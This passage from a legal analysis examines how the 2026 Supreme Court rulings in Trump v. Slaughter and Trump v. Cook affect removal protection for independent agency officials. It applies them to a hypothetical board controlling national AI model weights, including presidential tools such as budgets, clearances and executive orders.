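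The FTC also decides cases itself, and a company that ignores its orders may face penalties before any court has heard the dispute. Finally, it sues on behalf of the United States, and one such suit ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025. On the power to sue, Roberts relied on *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission, which held that deciding to sue over a breach of the law is part of the President's duty to execute the law.

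Roberts did not say whether one of the three powers alone would have been enough, but his reasoning suggests that it would. He wrote that the only part of *Humphrey's Executor* that survives concerns an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power", and he rejected the idea that a power can be partly executive. An agency that only made binding rules would not fit that description.

Slaughter conceded, among other things, that the President must be able to fire a postmaster at will and that *Seila Law* was correct. Roberts objected that her reasonableness test would still let Congress take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor answered that Congress had done nothing like that in about ninety years under *Humphrey's Executor*.

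### Why the Court discarded Humphrey's Executor

Before overruling a precedent, the Court normally weighs the quality of the precedent's reasoning, its fit with other cases, how well its rule works in practice, and how much people have relied on it. Roberts found that all four counted against the 1935 decision.

His criticism of the reasoning was well supported, since even Slaughter did not defend the claim that the FTC had no executive power. Justice Robert Jackson had complained in 1952 that judges used the word "quasi" as a bedspread to hide a disordered bed. The argument from other cases is weaker than it looks, because Roberts himself wrote the two decisions that did most to isolate *Humphrey's Executor*, *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Seila Law*, and both left it in force.

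Roberts listed five recent readings of the rule by judges and lawyers to show that it did not work. Some thought it protected every multimember agency, others only those balanced between the political parties, or only those that closely resembled the FTC of 1935. Sotomayor blamed this confusion on the Court's own emergency orders. The dates mostly support her, since four of the five readings come from 2025 and the fifth from a 2024 dissent. In the decades before that, the Court had needed to return to the removal of commissioners only once, in *Wiener*.

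The dispute about reliance mattered most for the structure of government. Roberts held that Congress had no legitimate interest in relying on the precedent, because the power it had gained belonged to the President. He compared Congress's claim to adverse possession, which lets someone who occupies another person's land for long enough become its owner.

He was also unimpressed by the age of the practice. Legislative vetoes let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, and Congress had written nearly 300 of them into statutes over about fifty years when the Court struck them down in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Sotomayor answers persuasively that the legislative veto broke explicit constitutional rules about how Congress makes law, whereas no clause mentions the President's removal power. Long practice is better evidence of what the Constitution permits when the text is silent.

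### The questions left open

Roberts said he did not need to define the outer bounds of executive power, and he named several officials whose status the Court was not deciding. Thomas joined all of the opinion except this part, so only five Justices joined this part.

Some bodies may have no executive power at all. Roberts cited *Buckley*'s distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can merely assist Congress in making laws. He added that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. His other examples were the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University, all chartered by Congress. These are less useful for designing an agency because they don't govern anyone.

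A second group performs functions that institutions outside the executive branch have traditionally handled. Roberts gave one example, the Federal Reserve, which is the subject of *Trump v. Cook*. Because the parties had not argued about specialized courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges, he set those aside too.

The majority did not directly address inferior officers or the civil service. Under older cases, whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss that official, and Congress may restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers appointed by a department head. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have cast doubt on both principles. If so, a President might be able to bypass an agency's leaders and fire their subordinates.

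Sotomayor's main complaint about the new rule is that the majority "simply refuses to explain where its theory leads or where it ends". She asked why Tax Court judges might keep their protection from removal when Roberts had just classified the FTC's decisions in individual cases as executive. She also pointed out that Madison's "chain of dependence", which the majority quoted with approval, runs down to "the lowest officers". A clerk who enforces a regulation uses some executive power. At oral argument, the government's lawyer had accepted that his logic extended to inferior officers.

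Her objection is strongest for borderline officials and bodies. Roberts offered no principle that would separate a Tax Court judge from an NLRB member who spends most of the week deciding cases. But the rule is clear enough for an ordinary regulator. A commission that writes binding rules for companies and punishes those that break them cannot have leaders protected from at-will removal, and arguments about its expertise will not change that.

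### Gorsuch on powers that now pass to the President

Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately about the broad powers that Congress had given to independent agencies. Those powers survive the ruling. An agency that once judged disputes in-house can still do so, he wrote, but now under White House control.

One of his examples is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters according to the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", a standard that gives it wide discretion. In September 2025 its chairman objected to remarks by a late-night comedy host and suggested that the agency would have more work to do if broadcasters did not act. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said. Licensing frontier AI would give an official similar leverage over a developer whose model or chief executive had annoyed the White House.

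Congress would struggle to take such powers back. A bare majority in each chamber can create an agency if the President signs the bill, but a President who benefits from the agency's powers will probably veto a bill to reduce them. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet and looks to the courts instead. One tool he wants them to use is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it claims an extraordinary power.

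No other Justice joined his opinion, but the Court already applies the major questions doctrine. A statute that tells a board to license "safe" AI models and leaves the rest to its members could therefore be open to legal challenge even if nobody disputed the members' tenure. A narrower statute would be hard to draft because the technology changes so fast.

### The ruling's first months

The law firm Proskauer predicted in *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* that the labor board's matching protection against removal would fall too. The Congressional Research Service thought the President could now probably remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. Some of the harder disputes since July 2026 concern people who rank below commission members.

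In the leading case, which began before the ruling, the Justice Department dismissed two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, in February 2025. Immigration judges work for the department and are not part of the ordinary courts. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supports the two judges, says civil service law required a good reason and at least 30 days' written notice. The administration replied that immigration judges are officers of the United States and that Congress cannot limit the Attorney General's authority to remove them.

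An official of the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) first ruled for the two judges because the department had skipped the required procedure, but the board then threw out that ruling. According to its staff's summary in *Case Report March 27 2026* (2026), the board reasoned that Article II prevents it from hearing immigration judges' appeals under the civil service statute. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) objected in *MSPB Strikes Down Tenure Protections for Immigration Judges* that the Supreme Court had consistently upheld tenure protections for inferior officers and employees.

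By then Trump could dismiss the MSPB's members at will. They may have ruled as they did because they found the administration's argument convincing, rather than out of fear. But federal employees who challenge a dismissal now often have to start with a board whose members the President can replace.

Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reports that all the active judges of the Federal Circuit, a specialized appeals court, agreed to hear the appeal of the two fired immigration judges. In August, CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* reported that the court would take up the case in the fall. The administration has used the same argument to justify many other dismissals.

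Other judges have been less receptive to the administration. Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, argues that two rulings, one of them in the case of the fired federal prosecutor Maurene Comey, undercut the claim that removal power overrides the civil service statute. Chuzi represents fired employees, so he has an interest in a broad reading of both rulings. Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reports that in early December a judge allowed another immigration judge to proceed with a challenge to an "Article II" dismissal, without deciding the merits.

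The administration can also avoid the constitutional question by reclassifying posts. Civil service protections do not cover certain posts that involve making or advising on policy, and a President can add posts to that category. Gorsuch cites a 2026 regulation that adds tens of thousands, including some at independent agencies.

### Applying the rule to the example board

All seven members of the example board share its four powers, and a President cannot remove a member from only one power. If any of the four is executive, the members lose their removal protection for all four.

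The power to license private developers would be enough to make the board's removal protection unconstitutional. A licensing board would have to set binding standards, decide individual applications, and punish companies that trained models without permission. The FTC has equivalent powers. *Slaughter* decided only the position of FTC commissioners, but a lower court that followed its reasoning could not uphold removal protection for a licensing board. This conclusion is therefore as close to settled law as one about a hypothetical board can be.

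The President who wants the weights for a reckless operation can therefore dismiss the five members who voted against him. He doesn't have to accuse them of anything, and a short letter citing his administration's priorities would be enough. The two who voted yes could stay, leaving the board with as many members as the FTC had by the time of the ruling, after the dismissals of 2025.

Congress might respond by splitting the board into several bodies, each with one power, to try to keep some of them independent of the President. The licensing body would still lose its independence. The other three powers raise different questions. No court has decided a case about a government AI project, so the answers are inferences from what the Justices wrote.

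A body that only trained the models and held the weights would make no rules for private companies, decide no cases and bring no lawsuits, so the part of *Slaughter* about the FTC's three powers would not apply to it. Its lawyers could quote Roberts's remark that some offices have no executive power. They could add that his clearest definition of that power concerns an agency that carries out a law "against private parties".

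But Frank Myers, the postmaster whom the President could fire, did not regulate anyone either, and even Slaughter's lawyer agreed that a postmaster's work was purely executive. Similarly, the official in *Bowsher* calculated cuts to the federal budget, and the Court held that he was executing the law. An AGI project would spend public money to carry out a program that Congress ordered, under officers the President appointed. On the broad reading of *Myers* that six Justices now accept, that very probably counts as executive power.

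A judge could still read *Myers* narrowly, as Sotomayor does, but only three justices accept that reading. The project would have a better chance if it could show that bodies outside the executive branch have traditionally done this kind of work, an argument Roberts left open for the Federal Reserve. But there is no obvious tradition of such bodies training AI models.

Protecting the board's members from removal might not be enough, because the manager of the computing site can copy the weights and *Slaughter* leaves it unclear whether a President could fire the manager directly. *Perkins*, the naval cadet-engineer case, still supports some protection for inferior officers whom a department head appoints. In the immigration judges' case, the administration argues that Congress may not restrict the removal of inferior officers at all. If the courts accept that, a President who could not dismiss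 the board might get the weights by replacing managers until one agreed to copy them.

The power to decide on military use is the weakest candidate for removal protection, because neither the majority's approach nor the dissent's would protect it. Sotomayor writes in footnote 14 of her dissent that nothing in *Humphrey's Executor* would have prevented the Court from stepping in if a law kept the President from carrying out his own constitutional functions "in areas like war or foreign affairs". One test Slaughter's side proposed would also have denied removal protection to officials who exercise powers that belong to the President alone.

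The footnote does not rule out every limit on military AI. Congress raises, funds and makes rules for the armed forces, and it could refuse to fund the military use of a model. But it probably cannot allow such use and then give the final decision in each operation to seven board members whom the commander in chief can neither overrule nor dismiss. This is an inference, but few judges would reject it. Even if the President could fire the members, he might still argue that Congress had no right to give them the decision.

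Decisions about civilian users, such as a hospital or the Weather Service, do not involve the war power. They look more like ordinary management of a federal program, so courts would probably treat them the same way as the project itself.

Of the powers an AI board might hold, testing and reporting have the best chance of being shielded from the president's removal power. A body that examined frontier models and told Congress what it found would fit the words Roberts took from *Buckley* about investigating and informing. Its work would also resemble the FTC's reports to Congress, which counted in that agency's favor in 1935. Roberts said that Congress may still create independent agencies for that purpose.

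The case for protecting the testers from removal depends largely on how their results are used. Elsewhere in the opinion, Roberts counted the FTC's investigations of companies as executive work because the commission investigates in order to enforce the law. If a model that failed a test could not be licensed, the testers would in effect be making the licensing decision. A power to force developers to hand over their models would also invite a challenge, as a demand for documents did in *Seila Law*. The case for protection is stronger if developers submit their models voluntarily or another agency compels them to.

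Even this is uncertain, as two existing bodies show. The Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical disasters, and Sotomayor lists it among the agencies that the ruling is likely to bring under the President's control. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a watchdog that regulates no companies, yet an appeals court let Trump remove two of its members while they sued. That order was temporary, and the board's statute sets fixed terms without expressly limiting removal, so a testing body whose statute clearly limited removal would have a stronger case. Its members would still have to persuade the Court that they work for Congress, and a President who disliked their reports would have good reason to argue that they work for him.

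## The Federal Reserve exception and the protection it gives

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court Justices upheld the removal protection of the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the same day, six Justices ended the same protection at the FTC. If an AI board could claim the Fed's exception, Congress could still place a national AGI project under officials protected from removal by the President.

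### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

Lisa Cook joined the Fed's Board of Governors in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. Governors help set interest rates, which President Trump wanted lowered. On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. Since *Collins v. Yellen*, the President has been able to dismiss that agency's director at will.

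The accusation concerned two mortgages that Cook took out in 2021, before she joined the Fed, first on a house in Michigan and two weeks later on one in Georgia. Each time, she said the property would be her main home. Lenders often charge less for loans on main homes. Cook denies fraud. Her lawyers call the statement an "inadvertent error" and say she described one of the properties as a vacation home in other documents.

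Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump wrote on social media that "Cook must resign, now!!!" On August 25 he sent her a letter of dismissal, the first time in the Fed's 111 years that a President had tried to fire a governor. In it he accused her of "deceitful and potentially criminal conduct" and, at the least, of gross negligence. In his letters to the FTC commissioners he had cited only his administration's priorities, but this time he alleged wrongdoing because the Federal Reserve Act allows a President to remove a governor only "for cause".

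Cook sued three days later. On September 9 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction requiring the Fed and its chairman to keep treating her as a governor while the lawsuit continued. The judge thought that "cause" covered only conduct in office and that the Constitution entitled Cook to a hearing before her dismissal. An appeals court refused to suspend the order, so the government asked the Supreme Court to do so. The Justices heard the case in January 2026, and Cook stayed in her job while they considered it.

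### What counts as cause

Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with the government's argument that the President alone decides what counts as cause. He wrote that only the President can choose to remove a governor, but that courts can decide whether the President's reason satisfies the statute.

As a fallback, the government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough for removal. Cook argued that "cause" meant only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post. Roberts thought her definition too strict and the government's too loose. He required a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The reason must show that the governor is unfit for the job, and must not be an excuse to replace them with someone the President prefers. Otherwise any mistake could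 become a pretext for removal, and governors would have this in mind when they voted.

Roberts did not decide whether the mortgage allegations met this threshold, because Cook won on a narrower point. In two cases from 1901 and 1903, the Court had written that "notice and hearing are essential" before the removal of an officer with a fixed term. Roberts presumed that Congress knew this rule when it created the Fed in 1913. The President must therefore explain the evidence, give the governor a way to respond and set a deadline. This can all be done in writing, but a social media post telling Cook to resign does not meet the requirement.

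Justice Thomas replied that dozens of other statutes expressly require a hearing and this one does not. He pointed out that the officers in both of the old cases had lost. Roberts answered that they lost because, unlike Cook, neither had a protected term.

Under their statute, members of the example board would be harder to remove than Cook. The grounds it lists all concern performance in office and would probably not cover a mortgage that a member signed before joining. At oral argument the government also accepted that a statute listing specific grounds entitles the official to notice and a hearing. These protections would hold only if the Constitution allows Congress to restrict the removal of the board's members.

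### The national banks as precedent

The administration had not disputed that the Fed's removal protection was constitutional, but Thomas did. Roberts created the exception in the few paragraphs he wrote in reply to Thomas.

Roberts relied on the history of American central banking. During the Revolutionary War the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, which the government partly owned but whose directors answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton thought private direction was essential because private directors could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". He also warned that even the suspicion of political control would damage the bank's credit. The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, and the President could appoint and remove only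 five of them. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. Congress did not create another central bank until 1913, after a series of financial panics.

Roberts admitted that the Fed has more power than these banks had, but he thought it enough that the Fed follows the same principle, that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference".

Thomas answered that the early banks were businesses with no government power. They did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy. The Fed's Board of Governors, by contrast, writes rules for commercial banks, can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking reporting requirements, and bars individuals from working in banking. Paul Warburg, the Fed's main architect, modeled it on the German Reichsbank, and President Woodrow Wilson insisted on adding a federal board to supervise the new system. Thomas accused the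 majority of contradicting itself by holding on the same day that all executive power belongs to the President and that the Fed's governors may exercise some of it independently.

Thomas is more convincing on the history of the board, because nothing in the First Bank resembled a panel of presidential appointees regulating an industry. Brookings likewise predicted that historians would find Roberts's account superficial. Roberts has better evidence for the narrower claim that early Congresses wanted to keep politicians away from the money supply.

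Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. She asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. She thought the Court should not have reached the constitutional question because neither side had argued it. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, would have decided only the two points the district judge had addressed. He thought the judge was wrong on both, so he would have let Trump remove Cook while the lawsuit continued. None of the three justices said the Fed's protection was unconstitutional.

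Justice Kavanaugh, who like Roberts had voted against the FTC's protection, cast the fifth vote alongside Roberts and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. He gave weight to the Fed's long history of independence and feared that even temporary doubt about that independence could cause turmoil in the world economy.

### The second attempt to remove Cook

On the day of the ruling, Trump said it was based on procedure and promised to "take appropriate action immediately", according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*. The ruling lets him try again to remove Cook if she first gets notice and a chance to answer. Barrett doubted that he could, because the district judge's order barred removing Cook on the "grounds" in Trump's letter, which would include the mortgages. Roberts read the order as blocking only the dismissal made in that letter.

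Roberts had mentioned in passing that President Taft once convened a "committee of inquiry" to decide whether he had cause to fire two officials. On October 9, 2026, Trump set up a committee with the same name to investigate Cook. *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the hearing was to take place in private at the White House in early November, and that a transcript would be published. *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" on October 14.

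The committee's members are Trump's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett; his choice for Labor Secretary, Keith Sonderling; and Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They will advise whether there is cause to fire Cook. On November 6 both sides asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

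Cook then declined to attend the hearing, which the White House had moved to December 14 (Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026)). Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made. The committee has reserved the right to draw "adverse inferences" from her absence (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)).

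If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide two questions they left open in June: how serious a fault must be to justify removal, and how far to trust a finding by three people the President chose. Roberts did not say that the panel must be neutral, but he wrote that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens, which suggests that a court could consider Trump's wish for lower rates as well as the mortgage papers.

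The ruling may also protect fewer people at the Fed than it appears to. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* raises the question of whether a President could fire the heads of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, who take turns voting on interest rates. In 2019 Trump's Justice Department argued that the Board of Governors, which appoints them, could remove them without cause. The manager of an AI project's computing site could similarly lack clear protection even if his superiors were protected.

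### Could an AI board claim the exception?

In *Slaughter*, Roberts allowed that the President's at-will removal power might not extend to "functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* also highlights this phrase. Barrett asked whether history might support exceptions for bodies other than the Fed, and the majority did not answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for founding-era institutions that provide a precedent for independence.

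The features of the Fed that are easiest for Congress to copy would do the least to protect the example board's members from removal. The board already has the Fed's 14-year staggered terms, but after *Slaughter* staggered terms do not exempt a commission from at-will removal. The Fed also sets its own budget, while the board would need money from Congress each year. Congress could fund the board through license fees instead, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was also funded outside the annual budget, and in *Seila Law* Roberts counted that against the agency.

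Private ownership is harder to copy. Commercial banks own the 12 regional Reserve Banks, whose representatives vote on interest rates alongside the governors. The AI equivalent would be a set of computing centers that developers own and whose representatives have seats when the board decides who can use the models. Companies that need licenses would then help run the body that grants them. Even this arrangement might not protect the board's seven members, because the Fed's governors work for a federal agency that nobody owns.

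The two bodies differ most in what they do. Roberts tied the Fed's exception to monetary policy, and he added in a footnote that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Licensing a frontier model has little to do with monetary policy, and holding model weights has even less, so Congress probably could not protect AI regulators by moving them into the Fed.

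An AI board's best argument would start from the reason for the national banks' independence rather than from their form. Early Congresses gave up direct control over a national bank because politicians would always be tempted to misuse it. A President who controlled the most capable AI would face similar temptations. He could use it to watch his opponents, influence what voters read or favor companies that supported him, and he might benefit well before anyone noticed the damage.

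Hamilton's warning about suspicion also applies, because a hospital or an allied government might stop using a model if it suspected the White House of altering the model's answers, even if nobody had. And since Roberts refused to keep the central bank "trapped in amber", the board's lawyers could ask him to extend an old principle to AI.

The argument that AI is too dangerous to leave under the President's control probably fails because it would justify too much. Prosecutors, tax inspectors and soldiers are also dangerous under a President who misuses them, and nobody on the Court thinks this allows Congress to put the whole army under an independent board. The Fed's defenders could point to two national banks that Congress kept at a distance from the President, but no founding-era body did anything like building or controlling AI. The early boards that handled the national debt and the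 states' war accounts may have had some independence, but their work was also financial. If judges treated an AGI project as a source of military power, early precedent would favor the President, since the first Congress left the organization of the War Department to him.

An AI board would also lack two practical advantages that the Fed had. The administration conceded that the Fed's protection was constitutional, but it would have no reason to concede the same for a board that could refuse the President the use of a powerful model. Kavanaugh's fear of unsettling the economy depended on markets having relied on the Fed for a century, and a new board would have no such history.

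The three *Slaughter* dissenters might uphold the board's removal protection for licensing and testing, though perhaps not for military use. The board would then need two more votes. Roberts and Kavanaugh are the obvious candidates because only they voted both against the FTC and for the Fed, but both relied on a history of central banking that AI does not share.

### Whether a dismissed official can stay at work

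A protected official who wins in court may still be out of office during the months when their presence matters. To stay in office while the case proceeds, the official needs a preliminary injunction like Cook's. A judge will consider whether the official is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that no later ruling could repair, how the harms to each side compare, and what serves the public interest.

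The government argued in *Cook* that no court could order that a governor be kept in office, and that a judge could at most award back pay after the case was over. Roberts replied that a President could then remove a governor for an absurd reason and keep her out for as long as the lawsuit lasted. According to a nineteenth-century treatise that both sides cited, courts of equity, which issued injunctions, could not finally decide who held an office but could protect the person occupying it until another court decided. Thomas objected that in 237 years the Supreme Court had never upheld an injunction against a President's removal of an executive officer. The remedy is unusual, although few Presidents before Trump had fired officials with this kind of protection.

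Lower courts had ordered that each of five officials could keep working, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend all of these orders. The Congressional Research Service compares the results:

| Official | Post | Supreme Court's response | Effect during the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwynne Wilcox | Member, National Labor Relations Board | Suspended the order | Out of office |
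| Cathy Harris | Member, Merit Systems Protection Board | Suspended the order | Out of office |
| Rebecca Slaughter | Commissioner, FTC | Suspended the order, without explanation | Out of office |
| Lisa Cook | Governor, Federal Reserve | Refused to suspend the order | Still at work |
| Shira Perlmutter | Register of Copyrights | Refused to suspend the order, without ruling on the merits | Still at work |

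In the case of Wilcox and Harris, the Court thought that letting a dismissed officer keep using executive power would harm the government more than being shut out would harm the officer. It also wanted to avoid a cycle of removals and reinstatements. Justice Jackson rejected the first reason when the government relied on it against Cook. She wrote that the President loses nothing by having to keep an official if the law did not allow the firing.

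The results match the Justices' view of who would eventually win, except in Perlmutter's case, which the Court left undecided. After *Slaughter*, a judge would expect the President to win against the five members of the example board who refused to hand over the weights, so they would probably have to leave office when his letter arrived and stay out while they sued.

Even a judge who sided with the five members would have to direct the order at the right people. Cook's injunction binds the Fed and its chairman, not the President. At the example board, the equivalent order would bind the two members who voted for the President's plan and perhaps the manager of the computing site. If they obeyed, the five could return and vote, but the order could not undo anything the others had done before the judge signed it.

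### The delays

President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey in October 1933, and Humphrey's estate won his back pay in May 1935, 19 months later. Slaughter's case took 15 months from her dismissal to the final ruling, even though the Supreme Court accepted it before the appeals court ruled. Wilcox and Harris also asked the Justices to hear their cases early, but the Court declined, according to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*.

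Cook got her injunction 15 days after Trump's letter. The Supreme Court then spent more than nine months on the government's request to suspend it. Alito complained that this had brought the case to a standstill in the lower courts. By early December 2026, more than 15 months after the letter, no court had made a final decision on whether Trump had cause to fire her.

AI can change a great deal in that time. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By November, the foundation had verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for the company's models. These results came about eight months after the launch, less time than the Court spent on Cook's injunction alone. A board member who won reinstatement after 15 months might return to a project whose models had little in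 common with the ones she was dismissed over.

Delay helps whoever holds the office in the meantime. Cook, for example, has kept her vote on interest rates throughout. If the example board had the Fed's protection, its members could also keep voting while the President gathered evidence, gave notice and waited for their answers. Without that protection, the President and the members he had kept would control the board during those months, and they could copy the weights for the armed forces long before an appeal was heard. A court that ruled for the dismissed members a year later could not be sure of recovering every copy, whereas the Fed can reverse a bad interest rate decision at a later meeting.

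## How a President directs an agency or an AI developer without firing anyone

If the courts upheld the example board's removal protection, the President could not dismiss the five members who refused to give him the weights. He could still choose who leads the board, tell its lawyers how to interpret the law, withhold its funding and suspend its members' security clearances. He could also turn to the private companies that build similar models. All of these methods are more effective when officials lack removal protection, because the President can also threaten to dismiss them.

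### Choosing the chair

Many statutes let the President pick a commission's chair from among its members. The Supreme Court cited the FTC's provision in *Slaughter*. Replacing the chair removes nobody from office, because the former chair keeps a seat and a vote. But the chair usually runs the agency day to day. Under a 1950 reorganization plan, the FTC's chair supervises the staff, assigns their work and controls spending, within general policies set by the full commission.

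If Congress copied these rules for the example board, the President could promote to chair one of the two members who voted to hand over the weights. The new chair could not reverse the vote, but he would supervise the manager of the computing site and could decide which employees had access to the weights. The other members could overrule him only as far as the statute allowed. Congress could avoid the problem by having the members elect their own chair.

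### Executive Order 14215

Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on February 18, 2025, 16 months before *Slaughter*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), relies on Article II and on the argument that voters can hold only an elected President accountable.

For decades, Presidents had made ordinary departments submit significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs but exempted independent agencies. The order ended that exemption, so independent agencies must now submit significant rules before publishing them, both as proposals and in final form. Their chairs must consult White House policy offices regularly, and each agency must create a post for a White House liaison. The White House budget office sets performance standards for the agencies' leaders and reports to the President on how well the leaders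 meet those standards. The order exempts the Fed's monetary policy but not its regulation of banks.

White House review could delay or reshape the example board's licensing standards, but it would not apply to a vote on whether to release the weights, because that vote is not a rule. The order's section on legal interpretation could apply to the vote. It makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Suppose the Attorney General wrote that the commander in chief is entitled to any model the government owns, regardless of the board's statute. The board's lawyers could not present the opposite view as the government's position without permission, and the manager of the computing site would have to choose between the board's instructions and the Attorney General's opinion.

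An executive order cannot override a statute, and this one has a clause preserving the authority that the law gives to an agency or its head. The five members could rely on that clause, but the order provides no neutral way to settle a disagreement over what the law means. A President might call their defiance "neglect of duty", which is a ground for removal under the board's statute. A court would then have to decide who had read the law correctly.

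### Money and lawyers

Congress appropriates an agency's money, but the White House budget office releases it in portions, a process called apportionment. Executive Order 14215 directs the office to adjust those portions to advance the President's priorities and lets it bar spending on particular projects where the law allows. An AGI project would be unusually exposed to this control because it would need huge sums for chips and electricity. The budget office could release money for the next training run while withholding money for safety tests.

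The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a President's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. A President who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and he may not delay it merely because he dislikes the policy. The Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, can sue to enforce the Act, but private groups may not be able to. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid, partly because it thought the Act probably barred the recipients' lawsuit.

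The President can also influence an agency's court cases through the Justice Department, which represents federal agencies unless Congress lets them use their own lawyers. The FTC may conduct many of its own civil cases but generally needs the department's agreement to appear in the Supreme Court. Without similar authority, the example board could not sue a developer that ignored its license if the Attorney General refused to bring the case. The department might also decline to defend the board's statute, as it did in *Seila Law*. The five members could hire private lawyers, as Cook did, but she was defending her own job, and a judge might decide that a dispute over the weights concerns the board's powers and gives its members no personal right to sue.

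### Staff, vacancies and secrets

When a post that requires Senate approval falls vacant, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets the President fill it temporarily, usually for up to 210 days. He may choose someone the Senate has confirmed for a different job, or a senior employee of the same agency. In 2017 Trump made his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, acting head of the CFPB, although the agency's deputy director also claimed the post.

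The Act does not let him do this with members of the multi-member boards that govern independent agencies, so it would not apply to the example board's seven seats. He could instead leave seats empty as terms expire, but with one term ending every two years, the board would take six to eight years to fall below four members, unless some died or resigned.

The President can influence the staff more easily, because he can reclassify their jobs as policy posts that lack civil service protection. He could plausibly reclassify a scientist who advises the board on whether a model is safe, but not a technician who repairs the servers. Employees and their unions can challenge a reclassification in court, but a scientist may soften her advice long before a judge rules.

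Security clearances may be the President's most effective tool. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said the President's control over classified information comes from his role as commander in chief. It held that a civil service board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Model weights with military uses would almost certainly be classified. If the President suspended the five members' clearances, they would keep their titles and salaries but could not enter the computing site or read the papers for the next vote. He could also prevent the board from publishing its test results by classifying them.

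*Egan* left room for Congress to provide otherwise, so the statute could make access to the weights part of a member's office. Courts can also hear claims that the loss of a clearance violated constitutional rights. A judge who had upheld the members' removal protection might see suspending five clearances as a disguised removal. That argument is untested, though, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a President on secrecy.

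### Who makes a decision that Congress gave to an agency

A bolder President might skip these steps and sign the order releasing the weights himself. The statute gives that decision to the board, and lawyers have disagreed since the early republic about whether such wording excludes the President.

Supporters of the unitary executive theory think a statute that gives a power to a department head merely names the person who will normally do the work. Kagan's 2001 article, *Presidential Administration*, made the more modest argument that courts should presume Congress meant to let the President direct the decision, unless the statute indicates otherwise. She did not apply the presumption to independent agencies, because Congress had restricted the removal of their leaders to limit presidential control. *Slaughter* ended that restriction at the FTC but did not change what Congress meant when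 it wrote the statute.

The law professor Peter Strauss argued instead in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007) that the President may supervise, question and press an official, but that the official must make the decision Congress assigned to him. *Kendall v. United States* (1838) gives this view some support. Congress had ordered the Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, to credit a group of mail contractors with the amount that a Treasury official found they were owed, but Kendall withheld part of it. The Supreme Court held that he had to comply, and that the President could not release him from a duty imposed by law. However, Kendall had no discretion over the amount, whereas the example board would have a great deal over the weights.

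Even Taft, in *Myers*, accepted that some duties might be "so peculiarly and specifically committed to the discretion of a particular officer" that the President might not be able to overrule him. But the President could still dismiss the officer afterward for using that discretion badly, Taft wrote. Andrew Jackson had already dismissed a Treasury Secretary over a decision that the law left to the Secretary. The Second Bank's charter let the Secretary decide whether to move the government's deposits elsewhere, and when William Duane refused to move them in 1833, Jackson replaced him with Roger Taney, who did.

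When a President can fire the decision-maker, a dispute over whether he can direct the decision does little more than delay him. That dispute could determine the outcome if the example board had valid removal protection. *Slaughter* concerned only removal, but its phrase "general administrative control" will help a President who claims the power to make the decision himself. On military use of the weights, the President would probably win under either view as commander in chief.

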